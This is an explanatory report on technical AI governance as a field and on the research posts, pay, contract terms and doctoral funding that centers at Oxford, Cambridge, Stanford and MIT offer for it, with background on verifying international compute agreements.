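# University centers that hire researchers for technical AI governance

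## What is technical AI governance, and how do universities employ people to do it?

Technical AI governance is the technical side of making rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and checking that people follow them. People in the field test what AI systems can do, work out whether a government could enforce a proposed rule, and build software and devices that let one party check another's claims. Many work for companies, think tanks and government institutes. Others work for universities, mostly in research centers, and the main examples are Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Harvard. The work requires knowledge of both computing and policy, but universities organize most permanent jobs around a single discipline. This mismatch affects whom a university can hire, who pays them and how long they stay.

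### The field and its uses

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research center at Oxford whose co-director Robert Trager co-wrote the paper, defines the field in nearly the same words. Its *Technical AI Governance* describes the field as a response to the gap between what policymakers want and what is technically feasible.

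The definition excludes most AI safety research, because work that makes a model safer or more accurate counts only where it supports governance. Reuel and colleagues sort their open problems by the reader's background, using seven categories that range from machine learning theory and cryptography to hardware engineering. Checking what a data centre has computed appears under five of the seven. That task also needs law and political science, but neither is among the categories.

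One of the field's three uses is finding where a rule is needed. For example, a researcher who tracks progress in AI video generation can estimate the risk from convincing fakes and warn legislators before the fakes are common.

Technical AI governance also involves assessing governance options. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China by setting technical limits on what a chip could do. Nvidia's A800 chip stayed within the limits but could still handle complex AI work. It was a top seller in China, according to Reuel and colleagues, until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. An engineer who knew how chip specifications affect training speed could have checked beforehand whether the limits allowed that kind of workaround.

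The remaining use is building enforcement tools. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that records a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so an inspector can later check the owner's account of what happened inside.

Reuel and colleagues caution that many of the tools are speculative and that some governance problems have no technical solution. They also warn that hardware that monitors a large AI developer could be used to spy on people with legitimate uses for the same chips, so its designers have to consider who might abuse it.

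### One task, four kinds of expertise

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. (A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.) Each state wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will show the other its models, data or code.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the inspector has to confirm that the computing the owner declares happened as described and obeyed the rule. The inspector also has to rule out undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

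**Machine learning** expertise is needed to check the declarations. A given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a month, so if the owner can show that nearly all the available chip-hours went on permitted work, too few remain for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this "compute accounting" as one of the main ways to show compliance. One way to audit the accounts is for the owner to save snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A computer that both sides trust then repeats the training between two snapshots and checks that it arrives at the same weights. Randomness in training can prevent an exact match, and a cheating owner may craft data to fake one. Someone who has never trained a large model is unlikely to anticipate either problem.

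The inspector can check a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k records at random will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing misreporting in one record per thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

**Hardware security** lets an inspector check that those records are genuine. Cankaya and colleagues' device sits on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world and computes a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short string that changes if the data change, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from it. The inspector keeps the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. When the inspector challenges a record, the owner sends the data to a secure facility, where software checks them against the hash, runs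 the agreed tests and releases only the result.

Most of the design effort goes into closing hidden channels. An owner could smuggle out the results of a secret run in the timing of data packets, or in packet header fields that are free to vary. So the device re-times the packets and overwrites those fields with random numbers, which the two sides generate together so that neither can choose them. Passive optical splitters let the owner see every signal that goes to the inspector, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The paper is a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A working device would stop the results of a secret run from leaving by the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the run inside the building.

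Some of this is possible with existing chips. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organizations. They used confidential computing, which is available on recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks the technique is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

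**Law** is needed to define what the inspector checks, including whether later fine-tuning of a finished model counts towards the limit, and whether the owner of the chips or the customer who rents them is responsible. Baker and colleagues add that a state might verify a limit on operations perfectly and still miss the danger it was worried about, because choosing a technical rule that serves the policy is a separate problem. Law is also needed to draft the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote sensing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

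**Diplomacy** secures inspectors' access to sites. On-site inspection has the strongest precedent, in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. Negotiators must also agree on where the secure facility stands and who guards it. For hidden data centres, states would have to rely on intelligence and satellite images.

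The four parts depend on one another, which is the best argument for hiring people who understand more than one. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the data centre, so that no cable bypasses their device. If diplomats can't negotiate that access, the device is useless. If they get it only after some years, the owner has to store a vast amount of data in the meantime, and the engineers need to know about that requirement.

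A hybrid researcher is someone who can do research both in machine learning or computing and in policy, law or social science. Nobody masters all four parts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) needed 27 authors from about two dozen institutions, and its lead author has a background in international relations, semiconductor physics and a decade of software engineering. The paper concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Much of that effort is research that universities could host.

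### Departments and centers

A university's basic unit is the department (in some UK universities, the faculty). It teaches a discipline, admits students, examines them for degrees and usually controls the permanent academic posts. Academics therefore choose new colleagues from their own discipline, such as computer science or law. A center brings together people from several departments to work on a topic.

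US universities often write the division into their rules. Under Stanford's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007), an independent center admits no students, confers no degrees and typically has no faculty posts outside the departments. A tenured professor must direct it. Anyone proposing a center must explain how it will affect its members' departments and what will happen if outside funding does not arrive. Stanford reviews its centers periodically and tells their founders not to assume the centers will be permanent. The City College of New York, in its *1.9 Centers*, bars centers from conferring tenure and warns against treating them as "alternate routes to faculty appointment".

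In practice, Oxford works similarly. Applicants for its doctoral studentships in technical AI governance apply to the Department of Engineering Science or the Department of Computer Science, while the center provides support and helps match them with supervisors. The center can pay for a doctorate and influence its subject, but it cannot award the degree.

Centers rely mostly on soft money, meaning grants and gifts that must be renewed, whereas the university's core budget pays for most permanent academic posts. A contract on soft money tends to end when the grant does. Grants also carry overhead, an amount added for the university's buildings and administration. At an overhead rate of 50%, a researcher whose salary and benefits come to $100,000 costs the funder $150,000. If the funder refuses to pay the extra $50,000, the university has to find it elsewhere, which can make even a generous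 gift unwelcome.

A researcher needs principal investigator status to apply for a grant in their own name, and the principal investigator is responsible for the project. A researcher without this status has to find a colleague to apply for them, and that colleague formally controls the money.

### The posts, from doctorate to professorship

**Doctoral students** usually take three or four years to finish in the UK and five or more in the US. British students commonly live on a stipend from a research council, the university or a center. One Oxford doctoral program pays fees and a tax-free stipend for four years; the stipend was £21,237 in 2024–25. In the US, the department or the supervisor's grant normally pays, often in return for teaching or research assistance. Students are almost never principal investigators. UC Santa Cruz lists them as ineligible, and Oxford excludes them from its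 internal John Fell Fund even as co-applicants. Stanford's 2025 policy changes allow a student to be co-principal investigator on a dissertation grant if the funder requires it and the advisor leads the project.

**Pre-doctoral fellows** are salaried researchers who have a first degree or a master's and have not started a doctorate. The post is more common in the US, where economists made it popular. It generally lasts one or two years and is funded by a professor's grant or a center's gift money. Fellows work on other people's projects and do not normally lead grants. A computer scientist curious about policy, or a lawyer learning to program, can use the post to find out whether the combination suits them without making a long commitment.

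**Postdocs** hold a doctorate and a contract of one to three years, again usually on soft money. The two countries differ on who may lead a grant. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, judges applicants on capability and does not require a doctorate. UKRI's *Individual eligibility* rules let a person on a fixed-term contract lead a project if the university confirms that the contract will last until the grant ends. A postdoc with one year left therefore cannot lead a three-year project unless the university commits to extending the contract.

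By contrast, Stanford Medicine's *PI Eligibility and Waiver Process*, which restates the university's rule, reserves principal investigator (PI) status for faculty because PIs set the direction of research and train students. A postdoc needs a waiver for each project, normally from the department chair and the dean.

**Research staff** are employed only to do research, under titles such as research fellow, senior researcher or research scientist. Some stay for decades on successive grants. In the UK, 64% of research-only staff were on fixed-term contracts in 2024–25, according to Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, while 94% of academics who both teach and do research had open-ended ones. If a grant pays for an open-ended contract, the university can still make the holder redundant when the funding ends.

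Research staff in Britain come under the same UKRI rules as postdocs, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a senior researcher who is also a principal investigator. US practice varies. Columbia University lets researchers in some grades lead projects and requires others to get approval from the chair and dean. Stanford offers waivers for projects within large interdisciplinary programs, which seem to suit hybrid researchers well, but the conditions are strict. Before its 2025 revision, Stanford's *Principal Investigator Eligibility and Criteria for Exceptions* required that the project take up no extra space and that no professor in the program be qualified to direct it. A researcher whose skills fall between departments might well meet the last condition, but would have to apply again for the next project.

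**Tenure-track faculty** in the US are assistant professors on probation, typically for about six years. The department then either gives them tenure, on criteria that differ by discipline, or lets them go. The core budget pays most of their salary, and grants often cover summer pay. They can be principal investigators from the start.

**Tenured faculty** keep their posts until they retire or resign, unless the university can show serious misconduct or, in some cases, a financial emergency. Britain has no real equivalent, because Parliament ended tenure for new appointments and promotions in the Education Reform Act of 1988. A British lecturer or associate professor who passes probation, usually after three to five years, gets an open-ended contract but can still be made redundant. Senior British posts are therefore less secure than tenured American ones, but British careers depend much less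 on a single decision. The American tenure decision also affects centers, since Stanford requires a tenured director and hybrid researchers there cannot found an independent center until a department gives one of them tenure.

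## What posts do Oxford and Cambridge offer?

Oxford regularly advertises research jobs in technical AI governance, while Cambridge advertises very few. Almost all posts at both universities are fixed-term. Oxford contracts typically last two years, and the most recent technical posts require doctoral-level expertise. Cambridge's longest contracts are for posts on a new master's course in global risk, which covers AI as one of several topics. These posts involve a lot of teaching.

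### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is Oxford's main employer in the field. Its two directors are Robert Trager, who works on international relations, and Maike Osborne, who works on machine learning. It is part of the Oxford Martin School, which has more than 200 researchers studying global problems. The school belongs to the university's Social Sciences Division, but the initiative works across departments. The Oxford Martin School's *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, a job description from 2023, lists the Blavatnik School of Government and the departments of Engineering Science and of Politics and International Relations among its partners.

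The initiative is outside the academic departments, so it can hire a lawyer or an engineer without needing a department to accept them. But it has to draw its professors and doctoral students from those departments.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative runs its technical program jointly with the Department of Engineering Science and draws heavily on people from outside its own staff. *Technical AI Governance Programme* lists 18 people, including the two directors, eight doctoral affiliates, an outside research affiliate, and six professors or faculty affiliates. Among the professors are Alessandro Abate, who works on verification and control, and Philip Torr, an engineering professor whose chair is in computer vision and machine learning. Only Fazl Barez, who leads the technical work, has a research staff title.

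The doctoral affiliates do some of the field's best-known work. Ben Bucknall co-wrote the survey of open problems that defined technical AI governance, and Mauricio Baker was lead author of a major paper on verifying international agreements. Ben Harack, who led the 27-author paper on the same subject, is listed as a doctoral affiliate on the wider staff page of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

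That page also lists three postdocs, a legal researcher and the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in 2024. Most of the other people listed are affiliates, visiting fellows or advisors, so the page is a poor guide to how many people the initiative pays.

### What the Oxford jobs involve

Since 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has advertised three posts in verification. The first, *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2024), was for a project on workload classification, which means working out what kind of job a chip is doing, such as training a model or answering users' questions. The postdoc would study how to do this using the hardware itself, while keeping the owner's data private. They would report to both directors, help advise doctoral students and set the research agenda for technical governance.

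The other two posts closed on 9 November 2026. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies*, both researchers will look for ways to check that data centres obey rules on computing. The methods must protect privacy and withstand attack, so that rival states could use them in a future agreement. The junior researcher helps develop the project's agenda and supervises research assistants day to day. The senior researcher also pursues an independent research agenda, helps decide the project's strategy and builds relationships with governments and companies.

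Some of the technical jobs are closer to AI safety. The University of Oxford sought a *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025) to apply causal modelling, which represents what affects what in a system, to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The postdoc could also study the politics of risk frameworks or the economics of AI.

The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) was a narrower post. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and this researcher would track whether a model's safety properties persist as it continues to learn. A regulator might need to know this, because passing a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave after it changes. A machine learning group with no interest in regulation could do the same research, so the post only just fits the definition of technical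 AI governance.

In spring 2026 the initiative was also recruiting for three policy posts at the University of Oxford: *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* (2026), *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law* (2026) and *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics* (2026). All three combine academic research with work for policymakers. They are not technical posts, but they show what the initiative pays for the policy skills it needs alongside technical ones.

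| Closing date | Subject | Grade | Salary | Length | Expertise in the advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Workload classification and verification | 7 (implied by salary) | £38,674–£46,913 | 2 years | No field named |
| June 2025 | Causal systems modelling | 7 (implied by salary) | £38,674–£46,913 | 2 years | No field named |
| April 2026 | AI and risk | 8, or 7 for a less experienced candidate | £49,119–£58,265, or £39,424–£47,779 | 2 years | Strong independent scholarship and policy engagement "highly desirable" |
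| May 2026 | AI and law | 7 | £39,424–£47,779 | 1 year | No field named |
| June 2026 | AI and geopolitics | 7 | £39,424–£47,779 | 2 years | No field named |
| September 2026 | Interpretability and AI safety | 8 (implied by salary) | £49,119–£58,265 | 1 year, perhaps 2 | Doctorate in machine learning, computer science or a close field; research experience in a listed area; strong publications |
| November 2026 | AI verification | 7 | £40,178–£48,700 | 2 years | Doctoral-level or equivalent technical AI expertise; practical or policy experience "ideally" |
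| November 2026 | AI verification (senior) | 8 | £50,067–£59,396 | 2 years | Advanced technical AI expertise; ability to do independent, policy-relevant research |

### Which skills are essential

The junior verification post requires technical expertise, while policy experience is only desirable. It is therefore open to a machine learning researcher who has never worked on policy, but not to an arms control expert with no technical training. The phrase "or equivalent" leaves some room for a self-taught engineer or someone who learned machine learning in a company. The senior researcher must be able to contribute to policy-relevant work, which is less demanding than requiring experience of it.

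Applicants for the interpretability job need a publication record at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or at established AI safety venues. They must also be able to run large experiments on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. None of the listed qualifications concerns policy. The initiative pays for the post, but it is in Engineering Science, and the criteria are much like those an engineering department would set for any machine learning hire.

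The initiative mostly seems to hire either technical or policy specialists and expect them to learn the other field on the job. This is a reasonable choice for verification. An attacker will exploit a technical mistake in a verification method however well its inventor understands treaties, and the initiative has lawyers and political scientists nearby. Requiring both skills would also shrink an already small pool of applicants. But a specialist who needs a year to learn the other field will use half of a two-year contract doing so.

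Oxford recruited more broadly at first. The Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, from October 2023, was open to people with doctorates in political science, computer science, engineering, law or policy. The postdocs would agree their projects with the team based on their own interests. By 2026 the initiative was recruiting for a specific subject each time, which makes it easier to fill a gap in a project but harder to hire someone whose work spans two subjects.

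One Oxford job, at the Blavatnik School of Government, required both technical and advisory skills. Applicants had to be able to do postgraduate-level research in computer science or a related field, and needed experience of securing AI systems and training models and a record of advising non-technical people. The work was remote, for about ten hours a week, and paid £18.80 to £21.35 an hour, or at most about £214 a week, plus holiday pay. It might suit a doctoral student or consultant who wants extra income, but it could not be a career on its own.

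### Pay and contract length

Oxford sets pay by grade regardless of field, so a lawyer and a machine learning researcher on Grade 7 earn the same. The small differences within Grade 7 in the table seem to reflect revisions of the pay scale. The gap between grades is much larger. The minimum salary for the senior verification post, on Grade 8, is £9,889 higher than for the junior one, on Grade 7.

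The contracts have become shorter. The 2023 postdocs were to last three years, but none of the research posts in the table guarantees more than two. The law postdoc lasts only one year, and its duties include contributing to funding proposals. If a proposal takes several months to write and several more to review, the postdoc could easily have left before the money arrives.

Short contracts also make it harder for researchers to win their own funding. Under UKRI's rule on contract length, a researcher who joins the verification project for two years cannot lead a three-year UKRI grant unless Oxford agrees to extend the contract.

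Administrators get longer contracts than researchers. The University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026) offered three years in the same technical program as the one-year interpretability job, which Oxford posted a day later. The initiative paid for both. The difference makes sense because someone has to keep the program running while researchers come and go, but it also suggests that the initiative could commit some money beyond a year.

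Longer research contracts exist elsewhere in the university. In 2025 the Oxford Internet Institute, a multidisciplinary department, advertised for someone to work on foundation models in its program on governing new technologies. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher* post was for 40 months, or until the funding ended in June 2029 if that came sooner. Soft money paid for this job too, but the researcher would have more than three years to publish before the next job search.

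### Oxford's doctoral studentships

Oxford also pays for doctorates in the field, which it calls DPhils. Applications for the 2026 round of Technical AI Governance DPhil Studentships have closed. The process worked as follows:

1. The applicant chooses one of two routes, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure* describes. On the direct route they propose a project of their own, and coursework is optional. The other route is through Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), an Oxford doctoral training center. AIMS students take a year of advanced technical courses, and the initiative matches them to a governance project that it considers a priority.
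2. They apply to the Department of Computer Science or the Department of Engineering Science. To be considered for departmental funding, they had to complete the application by 2 December 2025. The AIMS deadline was 28 January 2026. Later direct applicants had until 3 March, but only if any studentships were left.
3. They email the program's manager to say that they have applied. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative requires this step so that its own panel reviews the application.
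4. If the application succeeds, the student gets two supervisors. One comes from engineering or computer science and the other from governance, policy or law.

Barez, the postdocs and the faculty affiliates help keep each project relevant to governance. Every student also has money for computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?*. The suggested topics include overseeing computing infrastructure, auditing systems without exposing private data, testing models and writing technical standards. Students can use engineering laboratories with clusters of AI chips and equipment that monitors power use. This gives them an advantage over students at a policy school in studying, for example, whether a chip's power use reveals what it is doing.

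The paired supervision makes the training hybrid, but the entry requirements are technical. For example, one studentship from October 2026, supervised by Osborne and Trager, covers ways to verify how a model was trained and to audit AI systems privately. AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* requires a first-class or strong upper second-class degree in computer science, engineering, physics, mathematics, statistics or a related discipline. Candidates also need an interest in at least some of the center's four themes, none of which is about policy: machine learning, robotics and vision, control and verification, and systems that connect computers to the physical world.

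The studentships therefore teach policy to people who are already engineers, so a law graduate who wanted to move into verification would first need a technical degree or something close to it. But the students finish with an ordinary doctorate in engineering or computer science, which academic hiring committees in those fields will know how to evaluate.

TSG Lab, an Oxford research group that takes doctoral students and postdocs, describes the program in *Vacancies* as one of the few routes to full funding for research on AI safety and governance. The lab particularly recommends it to overseas students worried about fees. Visiting researchers usually have to bring their own funding.

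### Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity

Cambridge's main centers for AI governance are in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, part of the School of Arts and Humanities. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor*, a 2024 recruitment pack, lists three research centers in the institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on threats that could end humanity or cause civilization to collapse, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the opportunities and problems that AI creates. The third is the Centre for Human-inspired AI.

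The institute aims to combine the humanities with the technical sciences, and it employs computer scientists. But its school doesn't include engineering or computer science, and the institute has no technical governance program like the one Oxford's initiative shares with an engineering department.

Few of Cambridge's recent jobs have much technical content. The most technical was an October 2025 post at the Leverhulme Centre, on a two-year project to build a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI agents do real data science. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)* (2025) lists duties that include running agents on the tasks, building AI systems to grade the results and coordinating the companies and academics who supplied the tasks. Experience of evaluating language models and professional experience in data science were essential, while scientific writing was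 only desirable. The salary was £33,002 to £35,608, and the contract ended on 30 September 2026, less than a year after interviews. Knowledge of regulation wasn't required, though better tests of AI agents could help a regulator.

The closest to a hybrid post was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025), the center wanted someone with a doctorate in a technical subject, such as biology, computer science or engineering, to study how AI affects the risk from biological weapons and accidents. Unlike the Oxford verification posts, this one required some familiarity with policy writing, as applicants had to show that they could criticize technical policy documents. They also had to have worked with experts from different communities. A donation funded the 12-month post.

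Cambridge appears to have advertised no research post in technical AI governance in 2026. The institute's openings included a *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026), on the moral psychology of artificial minds, and a *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) on environmental catastrophe. The university's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) was for a program that helps civil servants and the public use research.

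The Leverhulme Centre and Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college, wanted someone to start work on data centres in spring 2026. The post, the University of Cambridge's *Research Fellow in AI, Climate, and Society*, covers data centres' effects on the economy, society or the climate, but not checking what they compute. A college donor funded it for 18 months.

In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was recruiting a postdoc to develop better ways of measuring AI capabilities, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The listing, *Postdoctoral Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, is evidence that the center can host technical work when somebody pays for it, so the humanities school alone does not explain the shortage.

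In an earlier round of hiring, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also looked more explicitly for hybrid researchers. Its *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)* post was open to people with doctorates in subjects from law to machine learning, or equivalent experience, but all applicants had to be able to engage with the technical side of AI.

### A master's course and the jobs it created

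Teaching has been the existential risk center's main recent source of academic jobs. In October 2025 the center was due to admit the first students to its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's course. It advertised two assistant professorships in September 2024 to set up and run the course, with salaries of £45,585 to £57,696. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024) gave applicants 11 days to apply.

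These posts had funding for four years "in the first instance" instead of the usual open-ended contract, so Cambridge might extend them but had not promised to. The two professors were to design the curriculum, do most of the teaching, coordinate the marking and recruit students. They were also expected to publish internationally significant research and win outside grants, mainly as principal investigators.

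That last duty is hard to fit into a fixed term. If UKRI's rule applies, a three-year grant has to begin within the first year of a four-year contract, unless the university extends the contract. The new professors would also be writing a course from scratch that year.

Cambridge then advertised a third assistant professorship, to start by September 2026. The university had money for only three years this time, again with the possibility of more. The salary was £47,389 to £59,966 (University of Cambridge, 2025), close to what Oxford paid a Grade 8 researcher that year. The teaching requirement was stricter than in 2024, as applicants now needed evidence of excellence in delivering taught courses, including lecturing, assessment and course design. That favors people who have already taught at a university over those from an AI company or a government institute, where a technical governance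 researcher may well have recently worked.

In 2024 the center wanted the two professors to complement each other across a range of subjects that included biotechnology, food security, nuclear weapons, asteroids and volcanic eruptions. It was not specifically seeking an AI specialist, so hybrid AI researchers and volcanologists could both apply. Anyone appointed might also report to another faculty or department, depending on their home discipline.

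The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk needed more than three assistant professors to run its new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. It advertised for a teaching associate in spring 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, from later that year, advertises for another to provide temporary support. The centre's *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience* invites applications from outside supervisors.

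In July 2026 the University of Cambridge was hiring again. *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a three-year post starting in November, with a salary of £35,608 to £46,049. The holder leads an elective module, supervises dissertations and helps to assess students. Applicants must have a doctorate and university teaching experience, but they need only the potential to contribute to research.

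The course gives the university a reason to keep the center going and presumably brings in a regular income from fees, neither of which research grants usually do. The center's leaders were open about this when the director, Matthew Connelly, left for Columbia University. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)*, they offered a one-year post from January 2025, whose duties included securing the center's long-term place in Cambridge. They planned to use the year to argue for a permanent directorship, which would depend on the success of the master's course. The first students were due to arrive only three months before the one-year post ended.

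## What posts do Stanford, MIT and Harvard offer?

Stanford, MIT and Harvard mostly hire AI governance researchers for a year or two at a time. The main employer at Stanford is a lab directed by a law professor, while MIT has a team of grant-funded research staff. Harvard mainly offers fellowships, often to people who already have jobs elsewhere. Unlike Oxford, none of the three appears to have advertised a post in 2025 or 2026 on verifying what data centres compute. Their technical posts are more likely to involve testing AI systems or studying how governments use them.

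### Stanford's AI institute and law school lab

Three Stanford units work on AI governance. The Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) supports research across the university and runs courses for policymakers. The computer scientist Percy Liang founded the Center for Research on Foundation Models within HAI in 2021. Daniel Ho, a law professor who also has a title in computer science, directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) at the law school and is an associate director of HAI.

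The three units once shared a postdoc on the governance of foundation models, but applications closed in February 2023. The closest current post listed in Stanford HAI's *Research Programs* is a RegLab postdoc that starts in 2027 and covers legal AI, AI in the public sector, and AI policy and regulation.

RegLab works with public agencies, from cities to federal departments, and much of its research concerns AI that the agencies use. For example, it studied the fairness of algorithms that help the US tax authority choose whom to audit, and drew national attention to demographic disparities. This work fits the definition of technical AI governance because it gives an agency evidence for rules about its own systems, but it does less to help a regulator check on an AI company. HAI credits RegLab's policy research with shaping federal executive action and state legislation, but doesn't name a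 particular law.

A RegLab postdoc will look for problems in government that existing AI methods can't solve, and develop new methods for them. Applicants need a doctorate in computer science, data science, human-computer interaction, social science or a related field, along with strong quantitative or computational skills. Python and experience with language models are preferred but not required, and applicants don't need policy experience. A political scientist who is good with data could therefore apply, but a lawyer without quantitative training could not, even though the lab is in a law school. Anyone who wants to start early should apply by 7 December 2026. RegLab will consider other applications until 31 March 2027 or until it fills the posts.

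The job has a good record of leading to permanent academic careers. Recent RegLab postdocs have become faculty in computer science at Yale, at Cornell Tech, and in two engineering departments at Carnegie Mellon, one of which combines engineering with public policy. None of them joined a law school's faculty. The lab helps postdocs with research statements, practice job talks and mock interviews. HAI doesn't report how many postdocs looked for faculty jobs without finding one, so the success rate is unknown.

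RegLab also hires pre-doctoral fellows. Stanford University's *Research Fellow, Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), Stanford Law School* (2025) lists a final deadline of 5 January 2026 for the latest round. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree in a quantitative subject and some programming experience; social science research experience was optional. Fellows build datasets and machine learning models, and the lab designs their tasks to lead to co-authorship on papers. Earlier fellows went on to doctorates in computer science, economics and political science, or to law school.

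Stanford HAI's *AI Policy Working Group* lets people already at Stanford do governance research alongside their degree or postdoc. It is open to master's students, doctoral students and postdocs from any of the university's schools, and they need no background in policy. Members spend about ten hours a week on a project and receive what HAI calls a moderate stipend. Ho leads the group with the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo and Rishi Bommasani, a senior research scholar at HAI. Its past work includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a technical AI governance project that scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models.

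HAI gives some doctoral students larger awards through its Data Science Scholars program. Each scholar gets about $29,000 a year and half of their tuition for two years. The money replaces part of their existing pay, which frees ten hours a week for the program and their own research. Policy is one of many eligible subjects.

Stanford's other AI postdocs are further from governance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Open Postdoctoral position, faculty mentor Erik Brynjolfsson* is for research on the economics of very powerful AI. Possible topics include market mechanisms and policies for safe AI development, but applicants must be strong in economic theory. The Stanford AI Lab offers two-year postdocs in all areas of AI, including its impact on society, and starts reviewing applications on 4 January 2027. Applicants name at least two professors they want to work with, so a machine learning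 researcher interested in governance would first have to find professors who share that interest.

### MIT's AI Risk Initiative

MIT's AI Risk Initiative gathers evidence about AI risks and how companies and governments are responding. According to its *About Us* page, its database covers more than 1,600 risks from over 65 frameworks and papers. The team also classifies incidents in which AI has caused harm and maps laws and governance documents to the risks they address.

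The initiative is part of FutureTech, a group of economists, computer scientists and engineers who study progress in computing. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and its Initiative on the Digital Economy run FutureTech together.

FutureTech's director, Neil Thompson, is the AI Risk Initiative's supervising principal investigator. Alexander Saeri, a social psychologist, directs the project, and Peter Slattery, whose doctorate is in information systems, leads its outside engagement. The core team has eight people, three of whom are also affiliated with the University of Queensland in Australia. Its most technical members are Simon Mylius, a chartered engineer who developed the incident tracker, and Robert Gambee, a software engineer.

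In 2026 the initiative was looking for another senior researcher. MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher* calls the job "a research staff role". The researcher would carry out systematic reviews and surveys of how organizations respond to AI risks, supervise junior colleagues, brief policymakers, track budgets and help write grant proposals. Candidates need publications in an applied social science or another relevant field, and at least five years' experience in applied research. They don't need a doctorate, and expertise in AI risk or governance is only preferred.

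The job doesn't require programming either, so this is a governance job with little technical content. A policy consultant who can run a survey would suit it much better than a machine learning researcher would. The selection process looks more like a company's than a university's, with a short test task, an interview and possibly a paid trial.

The contract lasts one year, and renewal depends on funding and the project's needs. In an earlier version of the advert, MIT FutureTech allowed remote work and had the researcher report to Saeri. The current version requires the researcher to work on site and report to Thompson, with Slattery giving day-to-day guidance. The team still slightly prefers people who can work late enough to overlap with Australia.

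Some of the technical work has gone to contractors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sought someone to build software that uses language models to find, screen and classify documents for its reviews. The initial contract was part-time and lasted six months, which might be enough time to build the software, but someone would have to maintain it afterwards.

Unpaid or outside collaboration can lead to a research post. An earlier MIT AI Risk Initiative staff list, *Team*, lists the behavioral scientist Kun Zhao as an independent collaborator, and Zhao is now one of the initiative's senior researchers. MIT FutureTech's *Opportunities at FutureTech* includes an early-career research post at the initiative. The MIT job title is technical associate, and the duties are reviewing evidence, analyzing data and supporting surveys.

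### MIT's postdocs and computer science labs

MIT FutureTech has also advertised a much more technical job, a postdoc in AI performance and safety. The researcher would run machine learning experiments to find out, among other things, whether anyone can predict a system's safety before training it. With a reliable method, a regulator could stop a dangerous training run before it began. FutureTech asked for a doctorate in computer science or a related field and practical experience of deep learning. The work included policy recommendations and governance reports, but applicants did not need experience of either.

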